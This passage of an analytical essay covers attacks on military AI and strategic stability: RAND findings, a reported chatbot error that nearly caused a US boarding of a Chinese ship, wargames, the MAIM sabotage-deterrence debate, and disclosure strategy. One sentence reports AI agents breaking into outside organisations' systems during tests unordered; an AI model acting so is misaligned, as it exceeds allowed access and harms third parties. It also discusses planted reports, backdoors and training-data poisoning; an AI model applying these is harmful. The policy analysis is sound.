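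A state that wants to avoid war therefore has a selfish reason to leave its rival's warning systems alone and to be seen doing so. It may also have to stay out of systems that share data, software or staff with them, since the rival can't be sure where an intruder stopped. The rival's trust is hard to restore after an intrusion, because even if the intruder explained exactly what it had changed, the rival would have to take its word for it.

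Independent checks reduce the damage a false alarm can do. On 9 November 1979, the headquarters of the North American air-defence command sent out a recorded attack scenario by mistake, and American fighters took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to a diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

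The same article describes how AI could defeat a check of this kind. One program summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes a response. An officer then sees three consistent documents, all based on the same invented strike. A saboteur could do the same by planting a single false report and letting the victim's own software repeat it.

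### From a damaged system to a wider conflict

Britain's Foreign Office commissioned RAND Europe to study how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. The resulting report, RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), was published on 29 September and starts from the observation that most research assumes the AI will work. A companion study of command and control (C2), RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict.

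RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises what researchers concluded from analysing five scenarios. Scenarios can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how often it would, so the findings are best read as a list of ways things could go wrong.

Adversaries and allies may take British defence less seriously if they believe that British military AI is vulnerable, even if that belief is false. A rival who expects British targeting software to fail on the first day of a war has less to fear from starting one, and an ally who expects the same has less reason to rely on British help.

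RAND also warns that attacks on AI may tip the balance towards the offence. If each side thinks that striking first would blind the other, waiting becomes dangerous for both. This shift is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues have doubts about hiding objects from military AI, and cyber defences may improve. But a government acts on what it believes about its own vulnerability, so exaggerated fears could push it towards striking first as much as real weaknesses could.

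The finding on attribution comes closest to addressing repeated attack and repair. RAND warns that confusing malfunctions with attacks can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Powerful attack tools are also spreading to groups outside government, which gives investigators more suspects.

As an army's AI improves, it becomes more reasonable to suspect sabotage, because sabotage accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose the AI makes ten serious errors a month by itself, and a saboteur causes one more. An army that blamed its rival for every error would be wrong ten times out of 11. If engineers then cut the ordinary errors to one a month while the saboteur still caused one, the army would be wrong half the time.

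OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests without anyone ordering them to. Tracing an intrusion to a country's computers therefore no longer proves that a person there chose the target.

RAND's last finding concerns systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If A jams a satellite that carries both data to B's artillery and orders to B's nuclear forces, B sees part of its nuclear command fail in the middle of a war. A meant only to slow the artillery, but B has to consider that A may be preparing a nuclear strike.

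SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues (2025) that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even when it isn't used in nuclear weapon systems. It may leave leaders less time to decide, and if they can't see the reasoning behind its advice, that advice may bias them towards acting. Tampering would make both problems worse. Participants in Kunertova's workshop noted that officials under time pressure may rely more on AI output that an enemy has compromised.

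An early opinion article in IEEE Spectrum compared the danger to stock-market "flash crashes", in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Markets now have rules that limit the effect of such interactions, but no authority could suspend the software of two rival armies.

Kunertova's participants thought that a state's response to an attack would depend on the target, the physical damage and the casualties. On that view, a government that learned that a corrupted model had caused 30 deaths would react to those deaths, and the involvement of AI would not necessarily make the attack more provocative. The speed and opacity of AI matter because they make it easier to cause such harm by mistake.

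RAND recommends that governments share information with allies about attacks and how hard they are to attribute, review serious incidents, and keep fallback systems. It also recommends setting clear red lines and having ways to communicate with adversaries. However, a red line against tampering with AI will have limited effect if neither side can tell tampering from a bug.

### The Chinese ship

American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that it carried components of a nuclear weapons programme, which shows how hard that distinction could be to make under pressure. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

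Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays what sources told CNN. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which the officers who received it treated like any other. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely, found that AI had helped produce the report, and stopped the operation. One source said the report "almost started a war".

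CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Homeland Security News Wire describes the supposed cargo as bound for Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going or what it was carrying. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

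All these accounts describe an ordinary AI mistake, and none mentions tampering. But a deliberate attack could have delivered the same false report to the same people. Investigators would have had to consider at least four causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Why it might mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot's own mistake | No source supports the claim about the cargo | A backdoor could leave the same evidence |
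| False material planted online | A web page or shipping record supports the claim | The page's author may have made an honest mistake |
| A backdoor in the model | The error returns whenever a certain word appears | Ordinary training can create such a flaw by accident |
| An intruder who changed the model or its files | A checksum differs from that of a trusted copy | An authorised update could also change the checksum |

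Asking the chatbot the same question again might not settle the matter, because it may answer correctly the second time. Investigators would need the original question, every document the chatbot retrieved, and a saved copy of the exact model. They could examine all this over several weeks, but the officers who stopped the boarding had very little time. Hindustan Times reports that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

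Even proof of sabotage would not have identified the saboteur. China had little reason to send armed Americans onto a Chinese ship. Iran might have welcomed a clash between its enemy and China. A criminal group, or someone who posted a false cargo record for commercial reasons, could also have caused the incident without expecting a clash.

If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have faced the same uncertainty. Washington could have explained that a chatbot had made a mistake, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that many internet users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own failings. They pointed out that an analyst had believed the chatbot, and that American intelligence had been badly wrong before AI, about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and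 the Sudanese medicine factory that the United States bombed. The comments suggest how a true account of a malfunction might sound to people who already distrust the country giving it, though they don't establish what the Chinese government thought.

### Evidence from wargames

Wargames let researchers watch people make such decisions, although the players know that nobody will die. *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China used an online influence campaign to exploit American anger about AI and lost jobs, and the crisis then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

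The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They also found that the foreign messages succeeded mainly because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. The exercise gives only indirect evidence about how commanders would react to a corrupted targeting model, because its players included law students and academics as well as former officials, and its scenario concerned domestic unrest.

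Participants in Kunertova's workshop ranked seven possible responses to a fast, lethal attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and put physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons in a second group. They considered a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics the most escalatory response and unacceptable over NATO territory. This suggests restraint, but the participants were responding to an attack that used AI rather than one that targeted it, and the scenario made clear that an attack had taken place.

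The most relevant experiment concerns nuclear command, not AI. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command systems had a cyber vulnerability, and some received a secret way to attack their rival's systems. The researchers tested whether players who feared losing their weapons would use them first.

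Wargame players who knew their own systems were vulnerable showed no immediate urge to launch nuclear weapons, though some wanted to give lower commanders or automatic systems the authority to fire, which raises the risk of an accident. The greater danger came from players who had a secret way to attack the rival's systems, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. If real commanders behave the same way, a state that has collected weaknesses in a rival's AI may take risks because it is counting on attacks that no longer work.

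## Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

A state can also threaten sabotage openly, hoping never to carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) builds a strategy on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

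"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this has a reason not to make the bid. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

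### The ladder and the argument

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures. The first is espionage, to learn what a rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data or hackers degrading a training run. If that fails, the state can launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. It can then bomb the data centre itself, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The most severe measures are threats against targets unrelated to AI.

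To keep the threat from starting a war by accident, they also recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable, so that a rival doesn't mistake minor sabotage for the start of something larger. They want governments to build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and eventually agree to inspections.

Some readers couldn't tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a post from the Washington think tank IAPS, explains that the original paper defends both. The paper claims that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and that they should make the resulting standoff more stable.

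The argument has five premises:

1. A rival with a decisive lead in AI would threaten a state's survival.
2. The state can see a dangerous project in time.
3. It can disable the project at a bearable cost.
4. The rival believes the threat and knows roughly what would trigger it.
5. The rival then holds back.

Deterrence works only if all five conditions hold. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

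### Whether a lead would be decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole control of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They think a state could gain such a lead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If a country is six months ahead when this begins, and its research then runs ten times as fast, it will have done work that would have taken five years at the old pace by the time its rival reaches the same starting point.

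In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that such a gap would open. They noted that China had stayed only about six months behind the United States and could catch up by stealing the leading model. Even a country that fell behind, they argued, could probably protect enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need an enormously complex operation to work the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver weapons by other means. If Fearon is right, superintelligence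 might make a country much richer and stronger without allowing it to safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

The main reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), argues that a small lead in time could become a huge lead in ability once a recursion starts, and that most leading AI companies are planning for one. A government can't base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong. The companies have a commercial interest in saying that their technology will transform the world, but a cautious defence ministry might plan for the possibility anyway.

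Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right, because fear of a disarming strike could by itself lead a state to attack first, as Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection as Fearon. That fear doesn't seem strong in China. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese officials' views agree that China's experts expect a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr also expects progress to be gradual and uneven, partly because new scientific ideas still need validation and new weapons still need factories.

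### Seeing a project in time

The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 from radioactive particles that weather aircraft had collected on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened, according to *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Superintelligence would leave no such particles, and neither side is likely to know exactly when an AI has begun to improve itself recursively.

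*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, sets out the problem in most detail. A spy agency can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Dozens of sites and laboratories may contribute to a project, and a breakthrough could come faster than analysts can report it.

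Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance in any year that its rival is making a bid for dominance. Its analysts would detect 90 percent of real bids, but would also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the bid is real is

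0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

If the government considered domination four times as bad as the war an attack might start, and was confident the attack would work, it would do better on average to attack. But nearly three in four of those attacks would target a project that posed no threat of domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race, arguing that states would have the same fears and bad intelligence if nobody had proposed MAIM. They add that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections, which leaves time to respond, although another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Their reply shows that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the danger. But projects are still hard to see, so the premise remains weak until governments agree to inspections.

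### Disabling it at a bearable cost

An advanced data centre is hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and an enemy could sabotage it while it was being built. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

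Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres support part of this, since a few drones did damage that lasted for months. But striking data centres in Virginia or Texas would be far riskier for China than striking Bahrain was for Iran, which was already at war with the United States.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country for long, because the country could rebuild its data centres or move the training run. Mazarr, summarising an earlier RAND critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Mueller, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The two sides of this dispute have different tasks in mind. An attacker needs to hit only the place where a training run is happening to stop that run, but would have to keep hitting new sites for years to keep a country out of the AI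 race.

A commenter defending MAIM in response to Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that theft could also count as sabotage, since stealing a model's weights narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is cheaper than bombing and less likely to start a war, but it gives a second country a system that neither country may be able to control, which is one of the outcomes MAIM is supposed to prevent.

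Covert tampering has a similar drawback. Modern War Institute warns that a flood of corrupted data could damage the part of a superintelligent system that keeps its behaviour in line with its owner's aims. A saboteur who corrupts a training run wants to make the model less capable, but might leave it capable and less safe. Destroying the cooling equipment wouldn't carry this risk.

### Believable threats and unclear limits

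Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, such as a missile launch. But AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could say which step would justify an attack. A rival could keep advancing by steps too small to justify one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. For example, American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

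That example also supports the opposing argument. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American policy, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, to explain why China might not dare to attack an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it could also protect the power plant beside a data centre. China would then have to decide whether slowing an American company was worth risking nuclear war, and the United States could reasonably suspect that China was bluffing.

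Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his RAND colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. International law generally allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent, and it is hard to describe a training run as either. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

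Even if the United States and China accepted each other's red lines, a third country might not. IAPS points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Since Russia has no leading AI project, the United States would have to deter it by threatening something else, which is closer to ordinary deterrence than to mutual malfunction.

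### Whether the rival would hold back

Rehman and his colleagues argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might fail, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Abecassis similarly thinks that an attack wouldn't hurt enough to stop a dedicated rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can help even if it doesn't stop the race. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. It may also avoid the riskiest methods, if those are the most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores repeated warnings and hardens its project anyway, other states learn something about its intentions.

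Formal models help explain when holding back makes sense. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match people across most tasks. The first to deploy it takes the whole prize, but if the system escapes control, both players suffer the catastrophe. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance of a catastrophe and D the loss it would cause each player. In a much simplified version of Tan's game, a player expects

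deploying first: (1 − p)V − pD

waiting while the rival deploys: −pD

If the other player is going to deploy, deploying first is better than waiting by (1 − p)V. The expected loss from a catastrophe, pD, is the same either way, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't make either player more willing to wait. If the prize V is 100, the damage D is 2,000 and the probability of catastrophe p is 10 percent, deploying first is worth −110 and waiting is worth −200. Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, but each expects the other to go ahead. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as D grows. As remedies, Tan proposes heavy liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize.

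Tan summarises a more hopeful model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model choose whether to start racing, whereas in Tan's they are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

Sabotage is easy to add to the simplified game, although neither result concerns it. Suppose each player can stop the other's attempt with probability s. A player that races and is stopped then faces an attempt by its rival, which it can stop with the same probability. A player that waits faces only the rival's attempt.

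| Chance that sabotage works | Expected result of racing | Expected result of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −110 | −200 |
| 20% | −120 | −160 |
| 50% | −105 | −100 |
| 80% | −54 | −40 |

Once sabotage works more than 45 percent of the time, waiting is better than racing. The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, because a player that can stop its rival reduces the total danger by not racing. This supports the basic idea of MAIM, but only for a government that fears its own project could cause a catastrophe. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would race however well sabotage worked, unless a failed attempt itself brought a large loss. With these numbers, deterrence depends at least as much on persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous as on building better means of sabotage.

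The game also assumes that each player knows what the other would do with victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) drops that assumption. In its game, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage and knows whether it would use this to violate state B's sovereignty, but B doesn't. A can signal restraint by accepting some loss, and B then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. As in any game of this kind, the signal can distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one only if the aggressive state would lose too much by imitating it. An aggressive state could easily make a promise, but it might be unwilling to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

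### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, among them clear attribution and a retaliatory force that is almost sure to survive and succeed. They find that each feature is either missing from MAIM or doubtful. MAIM differs from MAD mainly in what each side threatens, how long the damage lasts and whether attacking first gives an advantage.

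| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each side threatens | The other's cities and population | The other's AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How long the damage lasts | Decades, if the country recovers at all | Hours for a restored checkpoint, months or years for a destroyed data centre |
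| Whether attacking first pays | No, because enough of the victim's weapons survive | Possibly, if the attack stops the project and the victim limits its response |

Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which deterred war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM works only if first strikes succeed. A state whose data centre was attacked could still sabotage the attacker's own project, which might discourage the attack. But a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could perhaps block any attack. Its rivals would therefore need to act early, when they have the least evidence that the project is dangerous. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

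The shorter-lived damage from sabotage has mixed effects on deterrence. A government may be more willing to carry out a threat that would delay its rival by a year than one that would kill millions, which makes the threat more believable. But the rival may also be more willing to risk the attack. And if the United States is six months ahead, an attack that delays its project by a year puts China six months ahead, which gives the United States a reason to attack in turn.

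Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics take the nuclear comparison too literally. They used it as a teaching device, and think MAIM has more in common with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than with nuclear deterrence. They don't claim that MAIM depends on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, since an AI project becomes less attractive if it will probably fail, whoever sabotages it. They expect MAIM to last only until states can replace it with an arrangement they can verify.

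The Iranian comparison isn't very reassuring. Iran installed more centrifuges after Stuxnet, the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, and the two countries were at war by the following March. Iran had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so a similar campaign between them could escalate much further.

### AI-led research and scattered computing in 2026

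Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only assists people. By late 2026, the two were becoming harder to tell apart. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities.

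Neither company had reached full autonomy, but their reports make a decisive lead somewhat more plausible. They also show how a project could approach the red line without any single step appearing to cross it. A rival would have to decide whether 60 percent was too much, or 95 percent with one employee approving each experiment. It would know these figures only if the company published them or a spy stole them. The change at Anthropic took six months, which would give two governments little time to agree on what the figures mean and go through a series of escalating warnings.

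AI agents doing research are also harder to attack than a training run, because agents working on separate experiments can run in different data centres, including ones that serve ordinary customers. A state that wanted to stop this research might therefore have to attack many data centres used mostly for harmless work. But the agents would still need large amounts of computing power to test their ideas.

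Developers can also spread training across distant sites, though this slows it somewhat. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. That model was tiny by the standards of the leading companies, which have kept building enormous sites. The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, was Colossus 2, whose size (about 946 megawatts) makes it easy to find.

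If leading developers did spread their training across many sites, covert sabotage would be the first kind of attack to become harder. Suppose a run uses 20 sites and fails only if it loses six of them. If half of all intrusions work, the attacker needs about 12. If each has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance that the defender discovers at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single intrusion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for deterrence over a race, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would be left threatening each other with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

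### The conflict between watching and hiding

Barnett and Scher judge that a standoff based on sabotage can be stable only if each side can observe and sabotage the other's projects. A project's owner has good reason to prevent both. A satellite image that shows a data centre's size also shows the cooling units a saboteur could target, and a rival can use a list of researchers both to estimate the project's progress and to choose whom to bribe.

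Espionage makes this worse, because a spy who checks whether a laboratory is close to superintelligence can also steal the means of building it, and the victim can't tell which the spy came to do. Arnold thinks a state might also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced, and this would be sensible in a race under threat of sabotage. A rival that discovered the lie would have reason to distrust everything else it had been told.

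Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening of a project, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as a sign of hostile intent. But a company might harden its project to keep out criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It is hard to build security that stops a terrorist group but lets a foreign intelligence service see enough to be reassured.

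Mazarr would resolve the conflict in favour of hiding. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse, conceal and protect its own so that an attack wouldn't be worth trying. Mazarr concedes that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making AI industries more resilient, taking the Cold War as their model. A country can live with not knowing exactly what its rival has hidden if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, but if progress is sudden, a hidden and well-protected project is the kind a rival would most fear.

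Hendrycks and Khoja favour openness, with methods such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Counting chips wouldn't show whether they were being used for a recursion or for customer service. Inspectors could find out by examining the programs running on the chips, but they would also learn where a saboteur should start.

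## Revealing or concealing military AI

A government can open a data centre to inspectors to reassure a rival, but to impress the rival it has to reveal some of what its forces can do. Green and Long (2017) illustrate the difficulty in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The machine works, but it deters no one because the Soviet Union has kept it secret.

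That machine would have worked just as well if Moscow had announced it. A clandestine capability, such as a pattern that hides launchers from a detection model, is harder to use as a threat, because it loses much or all of its military value once the opponent knows of it.

The owner of such a pattern could claim to have it without giving details, but the enemy might not believe it, and proving it would show the enemy what to fix. Staying silent is also risky, because rivals who discount real but secret capabilities may become overconfident and use force, as Mahnken (2020) warns in *Selective Disclosure*. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, said in 2016 that the United States would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage", which leaves open how to decide between them.

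### When a secret is worth revealing

In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long base the decision to reveal or conceal a capability on whether its owner has another way to do the same job and how well the rival could respond. The table applies their scheme to invented examples from the contest over AI.

| | Rival can respond quickly | Rival would respond slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner has no substitute | Conceal: the only known pattern that hides launchers from a rival's model | Unclear: the only known blind spot in a rival's satellite cameras |
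| Owner has substitutes | Unclear: one of ten ways into a rival's network | Reveal: missiles that can hit a large data centre |

In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 podcast from International Security, Long argues that disclosure is most useful in a long peacetime competition, where it can change what a rival builds. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In a major war, a state uses what it has.

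Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking these submarines, which gave Washington a source of warning of major war that it could not easily get elsewhere. American leaders kept this ability secret because they feared that the Soviets would build quieter submarines if they found out. A spy ring led by John Walker, a navy communications specialist, gave the secret away. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that after Walker's arrest, the navy's top officer named anti-submarine warfare as the area of greatest potential damage.

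According to Long, the Soviets responded with longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay close to home under the protection of other forces. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to find them. In the 1980s U.S. Navy leaders spoke about that ability much more openly, including in testimony to Congress, because they now believed the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines however much they knew. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that it faced an obstacle too great to overcome.

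Both decisions fit the theory, but the history is more complicated. The Soviet Union had begun developing its first long-range submarine missile by 1964, about three years before Walker started spying, so his information can't have been the only reason for the change. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also mentions a long-standing Soviet preference for defence. American officials had also spoken publicly before the 1980s, and Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, suggests that their statements from 1970 onwards may have encouraged the Soviets to expect attacks on their missile submarines. Those statements may have revealed American intentions without revealing how well the navy could carry them out.

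Green and Long describe two shorter cases. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to expose Moscow's account as a lie. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have needed much time and money to change their procedures. The United States never told the Soviets about CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to interfere with their command systems, which they could have countered fairly easily. The evidence for CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence.

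A state can also reveal what a weapon does and lie about how it works. In the 1980s the Soviets knew that the United States had aircraft that were hard to detect by radar. The Pentagon reportedly fed the Soviets misleading technical information about these aircraft, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. But the Soviets might have failed to build one even without the deception, because stealth aircraft are difficult to detect.

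Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated a further danger, the spread of technology. A rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it, and so may other countries. This matters more when a small team can reproduce the idea behind the capability, as with many AI techniques, than when the capability depends on a huge industry. The Soviets, for example, could not have copied the American submarine fleet from a description. One possible reply is that a state can treat imitation as another kind of response by the rival and include it in the same calculation. Long has said that he and Green never meant their two factors to be a complete list. Even so, imitation changes the answer in some cases. A training method might look safe to reveal because a rival could not counter it, but a rival that copied it would have a better model within months.

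### Three kinds of disclosure

A government can reveal that an AI system exists, how well it performs in tests, or how it works.

A state loses little by admitting that it has a targeting system if rivals already assume it does. Mahnken thinks revealing a system already in service can make rivals reassess the military balance and wonder what else is hidden. A state might even reveal an abandoned project to make a rival waste money on countering it. According to War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure*, China has moved from hiding new weapons to displaying them, and paraded two new ballistic missiles in 2015.

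Software is hard to display, however. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because missiles, guns and antennas crowded their decks, while better American ships looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles inside the hull. A detection model has even less to look at, so rivals have little reason to be impressed unless its owner offers some evidence of performance.

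Test results can supply that evidence, but too much detail helps the enemy. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of launchers in desert and 50 percent in forest. An enemy with 100 launchers, half in each, would expect about 70 to be found. If the owner publishes only the average, the enemy learns that it would probably lose most of its launchers, but if the owner publishes both figures, the enemy can also move every launcher into the forest and cut the number found to about 50. Public test results for Maven from around 2024 revealed a weakness of this kind by showing that the system did worse outside deserts.

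Rivals may also suspect that the owner invented the figures. The owner could invite foreign officers to hide vehicles for the model to find, but the officers would learn a way to evade the model each time it missed one. Using the model in a war is more convincing. When the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in a day, other countries saw the scale of the strikes without learning which objects the model had missed.

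Revealing how a military AI system works usually deters rivals the least and does the most harm to the state that reveals it. A rival that has seen a model succeed won't be much more frightened by seeing its weights, which are what an attacker most wants.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on a rival's AI. A government could openly display missiles that can reach data centres, but would gain little from explaining a backdoor. It could also bluff. Mahnken suggests undermining a rival's confidence by hinting at capabilities that may not exist. For example, a state could hint that it had poisoned its rival's training data and make the rival spend months checking the data. That would be reckless if a nuclear warning system also relied on the data. A rival that later exposed the bluff would also be slower to believe a true warning.

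### When inspection exposes a state to attack

A state sometimes wants to reveal how a system works to prove that it is keeping an arms control agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it learned, and that these two requirements often conflict.

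Suppose country A monitors country B. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future benefits, B has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λ · G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most A can offer B for complying, G is what B would gain by arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, since A finds out either by catching the attempt or by seeing the new weapon. The right side is B's expected gain.

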